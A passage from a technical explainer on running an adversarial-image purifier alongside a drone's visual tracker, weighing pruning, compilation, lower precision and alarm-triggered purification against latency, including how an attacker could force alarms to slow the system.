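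Pruning removes weights or whole channels that contribute little to the purifier's output. If engineers measure that contribution on clean video alone, they may remove the ones that respond only to attacks. They would have to measure it on attacked images too, then retrain the purifier and repeat the defense-aware tests.

Compiled inference is probably the safest option. A compiler merges operations and selects the fastest implementation for a particular board. At the same numerical precision, the output should be almost identical, so the defense should work about as well. But many compilers also switch to lower precision for speed, which brings back the rounding problem.

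Jia, Li and colleagues say existing optimization methods could make their purifier faster, but they didn't test any. Wu, Yu and colleagues report no such tests for AADN. If a 256-pixel input lowered the added time to 15 milliseconds and 16-bit arithmetic halved that, SiamRPN++ and the purifier would take about 32 milliseconds together. That would be just fast enough for a camera at 30 frames per second, with almost no time left for other programs.

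### Purifying only after an alarm

A drone could also run the purifier only when a detector raises an alarm. If $q$ is the share of frames that trigger an alarm, the average time per frame is

$$t = t_{\text{track}} + t_{\text{detect}} + q\,t_{\text{purify}}.$$

The tracker takes 25 milliseconds per frame and the purifier takes 58. If a fast detector took 5 milliseconds and triggered the purifier on only 4 percent of clean frames, the average would be about 32 milliseconds per clean frame, compared with 25 for the tracker alone.

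The detector from the previous section can't provide this saving because it needs the purifier's output. A useful detector would have to work without the purifier, perhaps by checking simple image statistics or looking for sudden changes in the tracker's score map.

An alarm also comes too late for the first attacked frames. By the time the purifier starts, the target may already have left the search region.

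An attacker could trigger the alarm on purpose. With the times above, an alarm on every frame would slow the system from 33 to 11 frames per second, even if the attack didn't fool the tracker. Attacks on speed already exist for other vision systems. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes one that slowed an object detector on a Jetson Orin NX to 13 frames per second, and adversarial training restored it to 43.

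A purifier that always runs has a more predictable delay, which engineers can allow for when they set the drone's speed and following distance. If the purifier runs only after an alarm, they would have to either plan for 11 frames per second anyway or accept that the drone may lose a fast target whenever the alarm goes off.
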